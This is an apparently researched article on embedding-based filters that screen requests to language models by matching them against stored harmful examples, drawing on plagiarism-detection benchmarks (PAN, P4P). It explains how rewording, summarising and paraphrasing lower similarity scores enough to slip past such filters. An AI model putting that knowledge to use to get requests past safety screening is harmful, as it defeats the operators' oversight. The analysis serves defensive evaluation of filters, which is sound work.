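# How obfuscation defeats misuse filters that match requests against known examples: evidence from plagiarism detection

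## How filters and plagiarism detectors match text against known examples

An exemplar-matching filter screens requests to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. It compares each request with exemplars, which are stored examples of requests that the filter's operator regards as harmful. If the request resembles any exemplar closely enough, the filter blocks it; otherwise the request goes on to the model.

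Plagiarism detectors work much like misuse filters, checking whether a new essay or paper is a disguised version of a stored text. Exact copies are easy to find with a plain search, but a student who copies a paragraph will often change some of the words, and a person whose request a filter has refused may reword it. Both are examples of obfuscation, which changes the form of a text but not what it says or asks for.

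Research on plagiarism detection goes back further than published tests of filters that match requests against known examples, and there is far more of it. Foltýnek, Meuschke and Gipp, in *Academic Plagiarism Detection*, reviewed 239 papers on detection methods from 2013 to 2018 alone, and PAN, a series of evaluations that tests detectors on common data, has run since 2009. How much we can learn about the filters from this research depends first on how similar the two kinds of matching are.

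### The matching rule

Building a filter starts with collecting examples to match against. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) began with 15,237 English prompts labeled unsafe in a public dataset. Many were jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. They removed duplicates, very short prompts and malformed entries, and kept a prompt only if at least one of two existing safety models also rated it unsafe. That left 13,811 examples, which they call a codebook.

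The operator then uses an embedding model to turn every exemplar into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. This is done once, in advance. The model places texts with similar meanings close together in a many-dimensional space and texts with dissimilar meanings far apart (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026). BGE-M3, the model that Alanova and colleagues mainly used, produces 1,024 numbers per text.

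When a request arrives, the same model embeds it, and the filter measures how close the result lies to each stored embedding. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths, and dividing by it means that only their direction counts. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each list has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the first list to (6, 8) leaves the similarity at 0.96. Scores run from −1 to 1, and an exact copy scores 1.

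The filter keeps only the highest score. Write f for the embedding model, E for the set of exemplars and τ for the threshold, the score at or above which a text counts as a match. The whole rule for a request x is then:

s(x) = the maximum of cos(f(x), f(e)) over all exemplars e in E

block x if s(x) ≥ τ

Suppose the store holds three exemplars, a request scores 0.31, 0.72 and 0.40 against them, and the threshold is 0.66. The filter blocks the request because the highest score, 0.72, is above the threshold. The two low scores make no difference, since a request only has to resemble one exemplar to be blocked. Adding an exemplar can never lower a request's highest score, so at the same threshold the filter will catch at least as many harmful requests as before and refuse at least as many harmless ones.

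Some designs combine several known examples instead of using only the maximum similarity. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) bases the score on the three most similar examples, so a single chance resemblance counts for less. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares the request with the average of the embeddings of known unsafe prompts. This takes one comparison however many prompts are stored, but the average of very different prompts may not be close to any of them.

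### Filters in use and their thresholds

Several companies sell gateways, software that routes a business's traffic to language models, and offer this rule as a ready-made feature. API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* describes a gateway that blocks any text whose similarity to any one of the customer's "deny examples" reaches a threshold the customer sets. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* works the same way with "denied phrases" and a default threshold of 0.65. Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy* describes a product that keeps its list in a vector database, a store built for finding nearby embeddings, and reports a distance instead of a similarity, so a lower number means a closer match. All three products can also use a list of permitted examples and block any text that resembles none of them. A smaller product, OxideShield's *SemanticSimilarityGuard*, comes with 33 attack patterns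 already embedded and a default threshold of 0.85.

The products differ in which text they compare. Kong's compares only the user's latest message by default. API7's embeds each user message separately, because embedding a long conversation as one block dilutes the score of any single message.

The effect of a given threshold depends on the embedding model that produces the scores. For *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, API7 scored the same 250 test texts with five embedding models on 1 September 2026. The highest score that an ordinary request on an unrelated subject reached against a list of forbidden examples was 0.198 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 0.542 with Google's gemini-embedding-001. A threshold of 0.55 refused none of the harmless test requests with the first model and 55% of them with the second. API7 says a score is meaningful only relative to the embedding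 model that produced it, and for that reason supplies no default threshold.

WSO2 supplies a default threshold of 0.65, and its documentation uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small as the example model. With that model, half of the attack texts in API7's English test scored no higher than 0.448, and the highest-scoring harmless text scored 0.498. The comparison is rough because the two products' customers write different exemplars. Still, a customer who used that model with WSO2's default would probably miss many attacks that a lower threshold could catch without adding false alarms.

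Thresholds vary just as widely in other software. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) looked for software that makes decisions by comparing a cosine score with a constant. Most of it did other jobs, such as removing duplicate documents or reusing a cached answer. Frias read the code of 11 candidates and found that 9 did work this way, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95.

### Keyword lists, classifiers and judges

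Exemplar matching is one of four common ways to screen requests, and the others fail differently.

The keyword list is the oldest method. Kong's *AI Prompt Guard* describes a product that checks messages against regular expressions, which are patterns of characters, and Microsoft's *Custom categories* mentions blocklists that match only exact text. Such lists take little computing power and are completely predictable. They also don't account for meaning, so a list that contains "close the bridge" lets "shut the bridge" through.

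A trained classifier also starts from examples, but unlike an exemplar-matching filter, it needs them only during training. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until it separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. The model then works without the examples, and it can in principle flag a request that resembles none of them individually. Training takes time and data. Microsoft's standard option needs at least 50 samples of the unwanted content and can take several hours to train. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a much larger case, a classifier that the security company Sangfor trained on about 200,000 records and put into service on 30 March 2026. Over the next three months, the developers identified six kinds of threat that the classifier was missing and trained a new version of the model for each in turn. With an exemplar-matching filter, they could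 have added some exemplars of each kind without retraining the model, though that might not have been enough to catch the threats.

The remaining option is to use a second language model to judge a text against a written policy. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that reads the user's request together with the first model's answer and labels the answer safe or harmful. A judge does not match text against stored examples, so it does not depend on anyone having seen a similar request before. But it requires a full extra run of a language model, which Jaiswal and colleagues estimate can double the time a user waits.

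Real systems combine these methods. Microsoft has a "rapid" option that uses embedding search with a small classifier. *Spider-Sense* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses exemplar matching as a quick first stage for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. When a suspicious text scores above the threshold, the system reports a match at once. When it scores below, a language model examines it alongside the most similar stored cases. A plain exemplar-matching filter would instead let a request that scores below the threshold straight through to the model it protects.

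### Recall, precision and false positives

Three figures describe how well any of these filters works:

- Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the number of harmful requests blocked, divided by all harmful requests.
- Precision is the number of harmful requests blocked, divided by all requests blocked.
- The false positive rate is the number of harmless requests blocked, divided by all harmless requests.

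Suppose a filter receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and blocks 80 of the harmful ones and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its recall is 80%, its false positive rate is 1%, and its precision is 80 out of 179, or 45%. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the same filter, with the same recall and false positive rate, would block 8 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones, and its precision would drop to 7%. Precision depends on how common harmful requests are in the traffic, which is one reason why a figure from a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts is a poor guide to precision in service.

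All of these figures also depend on the threshold. Lowering it can raise both recall and the false positive rate, and never lowers either. A recall figure therefore means little on its own, since a filter that blocks everything has a recall of 100%. Alanova and colleagues used a threshold of 0.66 for all the languages they tested because it had the highest recall of those that flagged at most 1% of harmless prompts in a separate dataset. Even 1% is high for a busy service, which would refuse 10,000 out of every million harmless requests.

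To evaluate a filter without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Plagiarism researchers also use the terms precision and recall, but they count different units. *Overview of the 2nd International Competition on Plagiarism Detection* (Potthast, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2010) counts characters of text, so a detector that marks half of a copied passage has half the recall for that passage. A filter cannot partly succeed in this way because it either blocks a request or does not.

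### What each similarity measure registers

There are many ways to compute how similar two texts are, and each is sensitive to some changes and not to others. The survey *Understanding plagiarism linguistic patterns, textual features, and detection methods* sorts detection techniques into families, including ones that compare short runs of characters, vectors, sentence structure, or meaning.

The classic plagiarism detector compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters. The sentence "Engineers closed the old bridge after finding cracks in its main cable" has 12 words and so 10 word 3-grams, from "engineers closed the" to "its main cable". Replacing "closed" with "shut" and "finding" with "discovering" preserves the meaning but removes every 3-gram that contained either word. Five remain: "the old bridge", "old bridge after", "cracks in its", "in its main" and "its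 main cable". The standard measure of overlap, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of n-grams that two texts share by the number of distinct n-grams across both. The two sentences share 5 out of 15, so the overlap is 0.33, compared with 1 for an exact copy.

Longer n-grams are more fragile. With n = 5, only "cracks in its main cable" survives, and the overlap is 1/15, or 0.07. Their advantage is that two unrelated texts rarely share one by accident. The winning detector in PAN's 2010 competition used five-word n-grams.

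Potthast and colleagues describe three steps that the detectors in that competition mostly followed. The first narrows a large collection to a few candidate sources. It converts each document's n-grams into compact codes and selects the stored documents that share at least a set number of codes with the suspicious one, in effect a fast version of comparing Jaccard overlaps across the whole collection. The second looks for exact n-gram matches between the suspicious document and each candidate, and joins neighbouring matches into longer passages. The third discards doubtful results, such as passages that are too short. A plagiarism detector therefore searches long documents for matching stretches, whereas the filters described above give each whole message one score.

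The same detectors used several steps to undo disguise before comparing texts. One step sorted the words inside each n-gram alphabetically, so that small changes of order no longer mattered. "Cracks and rust" and "rust and cracks", for example, become the same 3-gram. Other steps removed very common words, cut words down to their stems, so that "closed" and "closing" count as one, and replaced each word with a fixed representative of its group of synonyms. If "shut" and "closed" share a representative, and "finding" and "discovering" do as well, the overlap of the two bridge sentences goes back up to 1. Synonym replacement fails when the dictionary doesn't contain the synonym, or when someone has rebuilt the sentence from scratch, because then there are no word-by-word replacements to undo.

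Another measure ignores word order. It represents each text as a list of how often every word in the vocabulary occurs, and compares two lists by cosine similarity. Most versions weight the counts so that a rare word such as "cable" matters more than a common one such as "the". Moving a clause within a sentence doesn't change the score, but replacing a shared word with a synonym lowers it, because words like "shut" and "closed" are separate entries.

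Four altered versions of the bridge sentence show how differently these measures behave. The last column uses plain counts, without weights.

| New version of the bridge sentence | Meaning | 3-gram overlap | 5-gram overlap | Word-count cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Engineers shut the old bridge after discovering cracks in its main cable" | Same | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| "After finding cracks in its main cable, engineers closed the old bridge" | Same | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
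| "Inspectors shut the ageing crossing because its principal suspension line was fracturing" | Nearly the same | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| "Engineers opened the old bridge after finding cracks in its main cable" | Opposite | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

In the last two rows of the table, the sentence that reports the opposite event scores far higher on every measure than the sentence that reports nearly the same event in new words.

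Embeddings are meant to fix this, and they largely do for light rewording. An embedding has no separate entries for "closed" and "shut". Both words appeared in similar contexts in the model's training data, so they shift a sentence's embedding in similar directions, and the first version in the table should land very near the original. In API7's test, all five models caught every near paraphrase of a forbidden example, at thresholds that refused no more than 5% of harmless texts.

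But embedding scores still depend on wording. Frias found that naturally written reversals of an instruction kept most of its words, with a Jaccard overlap of about 0.72, while faithful rewrites in fresh words kept almost none, about 0.06. The embedding scores tracked this overlap. In one pair, an instruction to "withhold the study drug" from certain patients became an instruction to administer it, and the two still scored 0.9608. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to "may be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

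Embeddings appear to contain some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equal amounts of wording with the original, the two best of nine model configurations separated them with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. The sets were small, with ten pairs per condition, but the result also suggests that a single threshold on a single score is a poor way to extract this information, because the score mixes meaning with shared vocabulary.

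Embedding models miss some kinds of change in meaning more often than others. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested models on triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that reuses its words but means something else. A model passes when the sentence and its paraphrase lie closer to each other than either lies to the distractor. Models trained specifically to produce embeddings were almost perfect when the distractor named a different entity, but did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour or size, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. Such a model would therefore probably detect a change from "bridge" to "tunnel" but might well miss one from "old" to "new".

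Paraphrasing also lowers embedding models' scores, though usually only slightly. In the *PTEB* (2025) benchmark, a language model rewords the test sentences before an embedding model processes them. On 18 of the 20 datasets, the embedding models scored lower on average than on the original wording.

These findings suggest that an exemplar-matching filter can make errors in both directions. It can refuse a harmless request that shares an exemplar's words, such as a question about how to prevent what the exemplar asks for. Rewording a harmful request while keeping its purpose lowers its score below that of a copy, by an amount that depends on the embedding model and how thorough the rewording is. The model matters because different models learn different notions of similarity. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* gives the example of a model trained to place paraphrases close together, which will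 not necessarily place a question near its correct answer.

### The case for exemplar matching

People still build such filters, partly because they are fast and need little computation. The exemplars need embedding only once, so API7's gateway normally makes one call to an embedding model per check, and the rest is arithmetic. OxideShield's developers claim that a check takes less than 20 milliseconds when the text's embedding is already in memory, and about 50 the first time. Yu and colleagues put matching first in their system for this reason, and use slower reasoning only for texts that match nothing.

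The filters are also easy to inspect. WSO2's filter can return the denied phrase that a request matched, along with the score. API7's filter logs the closest example for every request, including those it allows. If a filter refuses an innocent question, an operator can look up the example responsible and reword or delete it. Operators can't correct a trained classifier this way, by finding and editing one of the 200,000 records behind it.

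This kind of filter is also quick to repair, because a new exemplar takes effect once the system has embedded it, without retraining. Jaiswal and colleagues count this among the method's advantages. Chang and colleagues built a system that automates part of the process. It checks both requests and answers, and when the answer check catches an attack that the request check missed, it saves the request as a candidate exemplar.

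These advantages follow from the design and are hard to dispute. The larger claim is that the filters also catch disguised requests. According to WSO2's documentation, the filter can block a prompt similar in meaning to a denied phrase even if the two use completely different words. Jaiswal and colleagues say the method detects paraphrased and restructured attacks and works across languages, but they note that it struggles with new kinds of attack that lie elsewhere in the embedding space.

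Such claims assume that malicious intent forms a connected region in embedding space, which Alanova and colleagues state as a hypothesis. If it does, a few thousand exemplars spread through the region should lie close to most requests in it, however they are worded. If harmful requests are instead scattered among harmless ones, each exemplar helps catch only the requests close to it. API7's finding on near paraphrases is consistent with both possibilities, because a near paraphrase is close to an exemplar by definition. Distinguishing between them requires testing requests with the same aim but quite different wording, and API7's models caught far fewer of those.

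Vendors promise less than researchers do about matching text across languages. Alanova and colleagues set out to test whether English examples alone could screen requests in Russian, Chinese and Arabic, with no translation step. Kong warns in its documentation that the same prompt can score differently in different languages and may fall below the threshold in one of them. OxideShield describes its filter as optimised for English, and API7 tells customers to write examples in every language their users write in.

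## Plagiarism benchmarks and their detection rates by type of disguise

Researchers need to know which passages in a document are copied, where they came from and how they were changed before they can measure how often a disguise defeats a detector. Real plagiarism rarely provides this information, because successful cases go unnoticed. PAN's organisers therefore make their own cases by taking passages from source documents, disguising each one in a known way and planting it in another document. They then run the detectors on the result.

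### How PAN builds its test data

A program called the random plagiarist built the first collection. According to *PAN plagiarism corpus 2009 (PAN-PC-09)* (2009), it randomly varied the length of each passage, the share of each document that was plagiarized, and the degree of disguise.

The 2010 collection had 27,073 documents and 68,558 planted passages. Half of the documents under suspicion contained no plagiarism, so Potthast and colleagues could also count false alarms. About 40% of the passages were verbatim copies. A program had reworded another 40%, half of them lightly and half heavily, and 14% were machine translations from German or Spanish. People rewrote the remaining 6%, or 4,000 passages. *An Evaluation Framework for Plagiarism Detection* (Potthast, Stein and colleagues, 2010) reports that these came from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.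 The organisers call them "simulated" plagiarism because the workers were imitating plagiarists. Their instructions were to disguise the text heavily.

The largest comparison of detectors uses a collection described in *Overview of the 5th International Competition on Plagiarism Detection* (2013). Potthast, Hagen and colleagues built the collection from web pages that people had found while researching 145 topics. Each document drew its passages from pages on one topic, whereas earlier collections had often mixed passages into documents on unrelated subjects, where a sudden change of vocabulary could reveal them. Every passage had at least 50 words, and all the passages in a document received the same treatment.

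The organisers left some passages unchanged and put others through random obfuscation, in which a program shuffled, added, deleted and replaced words, taking some of the replacements from a dictionary of synonyms. The output is unreadable. The earlier example, "Engineers closed the old bridge after finding cracks in its main cable", might become "Bridge shut the old engineers after cracks finding its main cable". Because the meaning has changed, this is not obfuscation, strictly speaking. The organisers included it to test whether a detector can recognise a passage from its words when their order is lost.

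Cyclic translation sent English text through up to three other languages and back. Each chain used three different translation services, because a single service tended to return almost the original wording.

For summaries, the organisers used newspaper articles that human assessors had condensed to about 100 words, and planted the condensed versions in other news stories. An article and its summary mention the same people and places, which would make them easy to match, so the organisers also inserted names from the articles into unrelated stories as decoys. The collection has 474 documents with a planted summary and 1,896 decoys. The summaries are the only disguised passages in the 2013 collection that people wrote.

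### The plagdet score

PAN ranks detectors by a score called plagdet, which combines precision, recall and granularity. PAN computes recall in characters for each planted passage, then averages across passages, so a 50-word passage counts as much as a 5,000-word one. It averages precision the same way across the detector's reports. Granularity is the average number of separate reports per passage, counting only passages the detector found at least in part, and is ideally 1.

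F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

plagdet = F1 / log₂(1 + granularity)

Suppose a detector has a precision and a recall of 0.8, so that F1 is also 0.8. If it reports each passage once, the divisor is log₂ 2, or 1, and plagdet is 0.8. If it reports each passage in three pieces, the divisor is log₂ 4, or 2, and plagdet falls to 0.4, even though the detector has marked the same text. The organisers penalise fragments because a person has to check the reports, and one continuous passage is easier to compare with its source than several overlapping fragments. The logarithm softens the penalty, so seven pieces per passage divide the score by only three.

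Granularity has no counterpart in a misuse filter, so recall is the more useful figure here. But recall is measured in characters, so a recall of 0.5 could mean that a detector marked all of every second passage or half of every passage. Only the first resembles a filter's all-or-nothing decisions. *Overview of the 6th International Competition on Plagiarism Detection* (Potthast, Hagen and colleagues, 2014) also reports recall in whole passages, counting a passage as found only if the detector marked more than half of it. For all 29 detectors tested, recall in whole passages was within 0.1 of recall in characters. The recall figures below are therefore a fair guide to the share of passages that a detector caught.

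### Results from 2010 to 2012

The table shows the highest recall any detector reached on each kind of disguise in three successive collections. The last column comes from a 2013 run in which the organisers tested detectors from 2012 and 2013 on the 2012 collection.

| Disguise | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (verbatim copy) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Light automatic rewriting | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
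| Heavy automatic rewriting | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Human rewriting | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Machine translation | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

In 2010, automatic rewriting barely lowered the best detectors' detection rates. But none of the 18 detectors found more than 27% of the plagiarism that people had rewritten, and half found 13% or less. The detectors that did best on human rewriting were not the ones ranked highest overall.

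The organisers concluded that verbatim copies no longer posed a challenge. For the next competition, they cut the share of these copies from 40% to 18% and planted more reworded passages instead (Potthast, Eiselt and colleagues, 2011, *Overview of the 3rd International Competition on Plagiarism Detection*). The winning plagdet score dropped from 0.80 to 0.56, which the organisers attributed to the harder test. They warned that high scores on an easy mix could give the false impression that the problem was close to solved. An overall PAN score is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of disguises in the test.

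The mix cannot explain why recall on heavy automatic rewriting fell from 0.81 to 0.08, since that drop is within one category. The program probably altered the passages much more thoroughly than in the year before. The organisers wrote in 2011 that manual disguise is much harder to detect than automatic disguise, but their figures support this only for light automatic disguise, because heavy automatic rewriting was the hardest to detect that year. Detection seems to depend more on how many of the original words survive than on whether a person or a program removed them. Human rewriting is still more worrying, because the text remains readable and keeps its meaning.

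Human correction had a similar effect on translated passages. The 2011 winner, a detector by Grman and Ravas, recovered 88% of the machine-translated text but only 26% where a person had corrected the translation by hand. Its errors on human paraphrases were nearly all misses. It had a recall of 0.33 there and a precision of 0.99, so what it did report was almost always right. (In 2010 precision on human rewriting had been poor as well, at most 0.33.)

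The figure for human rewriting rose sharply to 0.66 in 2012, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better detectors, because the task also changed. Until 2011, a detector had to find the source of a passage in a collection of thousands of documents. From 2012 on, the organisers supplied the suspicious document together with a possible source, and the detector only had to identify the matching passages, so it could no longer miss a passage by overlooking its source. The human writers may also have disguised their text less thoroughly than the 2010 workers.

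### Short and long passages

The 2010 passages came in three lengths, and shorter ones were harder to detect. The highest recall of any detector was 0.91 on passages of 3,000 to 5,000 words, 0.73 on those of 300 to 500 words, and 0.40 on those of 50 to 150 words. Half of the 18 detectors recovered 5% or less of the shortest passages.

Part of the reason is that a longer passage has more word sequences that can survive rewording. A 50-word passage contains 46 five-word sequences (5-grams), and a 3,000-word passage contains 2,996. If rewording destroys 95% of them, two or three survive in the short passage and about 150 in the long one. Two or three matches could be a coincidence, so detectors routinely discard them to avoid false alarms.

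The organisers give a different explanation, which is that they had disguised the long passages less than the short ones because they assumed a plagiarist would not spend much time rewriting thousands of words. The 2010 figures therefore combine the effects of length and disguise, and cannot show how large either effect is.

The 2011 results suggest that length mattered less than the 2010 figures imply. The winner's recall is listed as 0.14 on short passages, 0.21 on medium ones and 0.09 on long ones, but as 0.40 overall, which is too high to be an average of the three. The three figures add up to roughly the overall recall, so each is probably that group's contribution to the total. Dividing them by each group's share of the passages gives recall of about 0.40, 0.55 and 0.33. On that reading, long passages were no easier to detect than short ones.

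### Twenty-nine detectors on the same data

Since 2012, teams have submitted their software to PAN instead of a list of results, so the organisers can run old detectors on new data. In 2014 Potthast and colleagues ran all 29 detectors submitted in the previous three years, including several versions of some, on 5,185 pairs of documents from the 2013 collection. The table shows recall for six of these detectors and the median for all 29. The last column shows precision on the whole collection.

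| Detector | Verbatim | Random | Cyclic translation | Summary | All | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.9996 | 0.042 | 0.088 | 0.036 | 0.342 | 0.929 |
| Gillam 2013 | 0.838 | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.259 | 0.885 |
| Shrestha 2014 | 0.974 | 0.832 | 0.853 | 0.089 | 0.838 | 0.859 |
| Glinos 2014 | 0.960 | 0.725 | 0.762 | 0.486 | 0.793 | 0.963 |
| Suchomel 2013 | 0.996 | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.563 | 0.766 | 0.725 |
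| Sanchez-Perez 2014 | 0.979 | 0.861 | 0.890 | 0.413 | 0.879 | 0.882 |
| Median of 29 detectors | 0.954 | 0.634 | 0.667 | 0.161 | 0.762 | 0.879 |

PAN's *Text Alignment 2014* (2014) offers participants a simple baseline program as a starting point for their own. The baseline recovered nearly every verbatim copy but less than a tenth of anything else. It was more precise than all but five of the detectors, so someone who looked only at the passages it reported would have rated it highly.

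The Gillam detector has the same weakness for a different reason. It is designed to let a company search for leaks of confidential documents without exposing them, so it stores the documents only as short codes that nobody should be able to turn back into text, and it looks for exact matches between codes. In *Evaluating robustness for 'IPCRESS'*, Gillam and Notley (2014) tried to make a rebuilt version more tolerant by also looking up slight variants of each code. On the 2013 data, the better documented of their two methods raised recall from 0.07 to 0.12 on random obfuscation and from 0.01 to 0.04 on cyclic translation. Recall on summaries stayed below 0.002.

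Sanchez-Perez's detector won in 2014 with a plagdet score of 0.878 and recovered more than 85% of the text in both middle columns, the highest recall in each. It recovered 41% of the summarised text, and only one of the 29 detectors, Suchomel's from 2013, recovered more than half. Shrestha's detector recovered almost as much translated text as Sanchez-Perez's but less than a tenth of the summarised text, so high recall on one disguise poorly predicts recall on another. The overall column doesn't show this because summaries make up only a small part of the collection.

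### Seeding, extension and filtering

The winner outperforms the baseline because it finds and joins small matches differently. Most detectors follow the matching, joining and discarding steps described earlier, which the organisers call seeding, extension and filtering. The first two come from seed-and-extend, a method biologists developed for aligning gene sequences.

Many teams used exact matches as seeds, such as runs of 20 characters or of a few words, sometimes after sorting the words. Sanchez-Perez, Sidorov and Gelbukh instead compared whole sentences in *The winning approach to text alignment for text reuse detection* (2014). They weighted words so that they could keep even very common ones without causing more false alarms. Two sentences form a seed if their cosine similarity and Dice coefficient both exceed 0.33. The Dice coefficient is twice the number of words the sentences share,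 divided by the total number of words in both.

With a threshold of 0.33, a sentence can be heavily altered and still match. The scrambled bridge sentence shares only one word 3-gram with the original, an overlap of 0.06, so a matcher that relies on 3-grams has almost nothing to match. But it keeps 10 of the original's 12 words, so its cosine similarity and Dice coefficient, computed from plain word counts, are both 0.87. Cyclic translation probably leaves many words in place too, and most sentences still have a counterpart in the source. Sentence seeds survive both scrambling and cyclic translation, which explains most of the winner's success in the middle columns.

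A summary removes the counterparts. Suppose that the source continues after the bridge sentence:

- "Engineers closed the old bridge after finding cracks in its main cable."
- "Buses took a longer route through the harbour district for eleven weeks."
- "Shopkeepers there reported their best summer in years."

A summary might read "The closure diverted traffic past harbour shops, which prospered." Of the three sentences, it is most similar to the one about buses, with a cosine similarity of 0.19, and the only words they share are "the" and "harbour". No pair of sentences reaches the threshold, so the detector has no seed to extend. Lowering the threshold to 0.19 would admit this match, but also many unrelated sentences that share two words.

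The simplest extension rule joins seeds that are within a maximum distance of each other. Alvi's detector joined seeds less than 200 characters apart and recovered 6% of the summarised text. Suchomel's 2013 detector joined seeds up to 4,000 characters apart, then, under further conditions, joined the resulting passages across gaps of up to 30,000 characters. Wide gaps suit summaries because the few words that a summary keeps are scattered through the article, and this is probably one reason for the detector's record recall of 0.563. Wide gaps would also explain its low precision. On average, a third of the text it reported for summaries was not plagiarism.

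The winning detector first joined seeds across broad gaps, then divided the result until each piece was similar enough to its counterpart. It also ran with both a cautious and a permissive setting, and returned the permissive result when the source passage was more than three times as long as the suspicious one, which is typical of a summary. Its precision on summaries was 0.999, so almost everything it reported was correct, but it missed more than half of the summarised text. Glinos's detector found somewhat more of this text by adding a separate search for clusters of an article's most frequent long words.

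In the filtering step, the winner dropped passages under 150 characters, and Glinos dropped those under 40 words. The organisers complain that teams used this step mainly to raise their scores on the competition's collection, and say such tuning is impractical outside a competition.

### Limits of the data

Most of the disguises are artificial, and their strength is hard to control. The organisers wanted the random obfuscation in 2013 to be halfway between the light and heavy versions of 2012, but when they ran the same detectors on both collections, it was about as easy to detect as the light version. The winner's 0.861 is therefore a result for mild scrambling, and no detector exceeded 0.28 on the heavy version. The 2013 collection also contains no human paraphrase apart from the summaries, and none of these collections contains text reworded by a modern language model, which PAN did not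 address until 2025.

Detection is also easier in a local collection than on the web. The 2010 organisers criticised many methods because they worked only when a detector had all possible sources on its own disk. PAN later tested the search for sources separately, using essays that hired writers had assembled from about half a billion English web pages. In 2014 the detector with the best balance of precision and recall found 48% of the sources, and 57% of what it retrieved was correct. The detector with the highest recall found 59%, but it downloaded more than 5,000 pages per essay, of which about 1% were correct. The comparison step cannot recover a source that the search has missed, so recall figures like the winner's 0.879 apply only when the detector already has the right source. An exemplar-matching filter can compare a request with everything it stores, so it doesn't have this search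 problem, but it still needs to have a suitable exemplar stored.

The 2014 detectors may also have had an unfair advantage because the 2013 test data were already public. No team reported training on them, but Potthast and colleagues say the results should be treated with caution. To check, they built a new collection by the same process, with only verbatim and randomly obfuscated passages. The winner's recall on it was 0.920, about midway between its 0.979 and 0.861 on the same two types of passage in the old data, so the detector probably had not simply memorised those parts of the test. The organisers ran no such check for cyclic translation or summaries.

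The evidence that detectors can fit one collection too closely is firmer. Rodríguez Torrejón and Martín Ramos's detector won in 2013 with a plagdet score of 0.822. When Potthast and colleagues ran it on the 2012 collection, it scored 0.668 and fell behind several detectors that it had beaten or nearly matched on the 2013 collection.

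## Rewording: synonyms, human paraphrase and machine paraphrase

A detector's recall on "human rewriting" doesn't show whether the writers swapped a few words or rebuilt every sentence, and a matcher handles some changes better than others. To find out which changes matter, Barrón-Cedeño, Vila and colleagues (2013), in *Plagiarism Meets Paraphrasing*, labelled every change in 847 passages that people had rewritten for PAN's 2010 competition, then checked which kinds of passage the detectors had found.

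### Kinds of paraphrase

A paraphrase keeps the core meaning of a text but changes its form. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues distinguish 20 types of change that can produce one. Some replace words, as when "the older trees" becomes "the aging trees" or "failed" becomes "did not succeed". Others change the grammar or structure of a sentence, for instance by making an active sentence passive, moving a negation, or joining two sentences with "and".

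Additions, deletions, reordering and what the typology calls semantics-based changes belong to neither group. Semantics-based changes express the same content in new words that can't be matched one by one with the originals. For example, "The scenery was altogether more tropical" becomes "which added to the tropical appearance".

The definition is fairly loose. It counts "very little vanilla" as a paraphrase of "a teaspoonful of vanilla", although the two phrases don't specify the same amount.

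The bridge sentence from earlier, "Engineers closed the old bridge after finding cracks in its main cable", shows what these changes do to a matcher that compares words:

| Change | New version | 3-gram overlap | Word-count cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | "Engineers shut the old bridge after discovering cracks in its main cable" | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Grammar | "The old bridge was closed by engineers after cracks were found in its main cable" | 0.15 | 0.82 |
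| Dense mixture | "After its main cable was discovered to be cracking, the ageing bridge was shut by engineers" | 0.04 | 0.48 |

The passive version keeps 11 of the 12 original words but loses more 3-grams than the version with two synonyms, because the added and moved words break up the original sequences. A matcher that ignores word order scores the two versions almost the same. Only the mixture sharply lowers both the 3-gram score and the score that ignores word order.

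### Which changes people make, and which ones hide a passage

The P4P corpus ("Paraphrase for Plagiarism") contains all 847 human-rewritten cases of at most 50 words in PAN's 2010 collection, each paired with its source passage. Three linguists marked the type of each change and the exact words it affected. To check consistency, two of them independently labelled the same 100 pairs, and their agreement was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Labels counted as agreeing only if they gave the same type and covered overlapping words, so 0.63 is respectable, but the labels are far from exact.

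The linguists found about 11,000 changes, or 13 per pair, which is roughly one for every three or four words. Replacing a word or phrase with another of similar meaning accounted for 46% of them and occurred in 96% of the pairs. Additions and deletions were next at 13%. Syntax changes made up about 8%, order changes 5%, and semantics-based changes 3%. The rewritten passages were on average 8% shorter than their sources.

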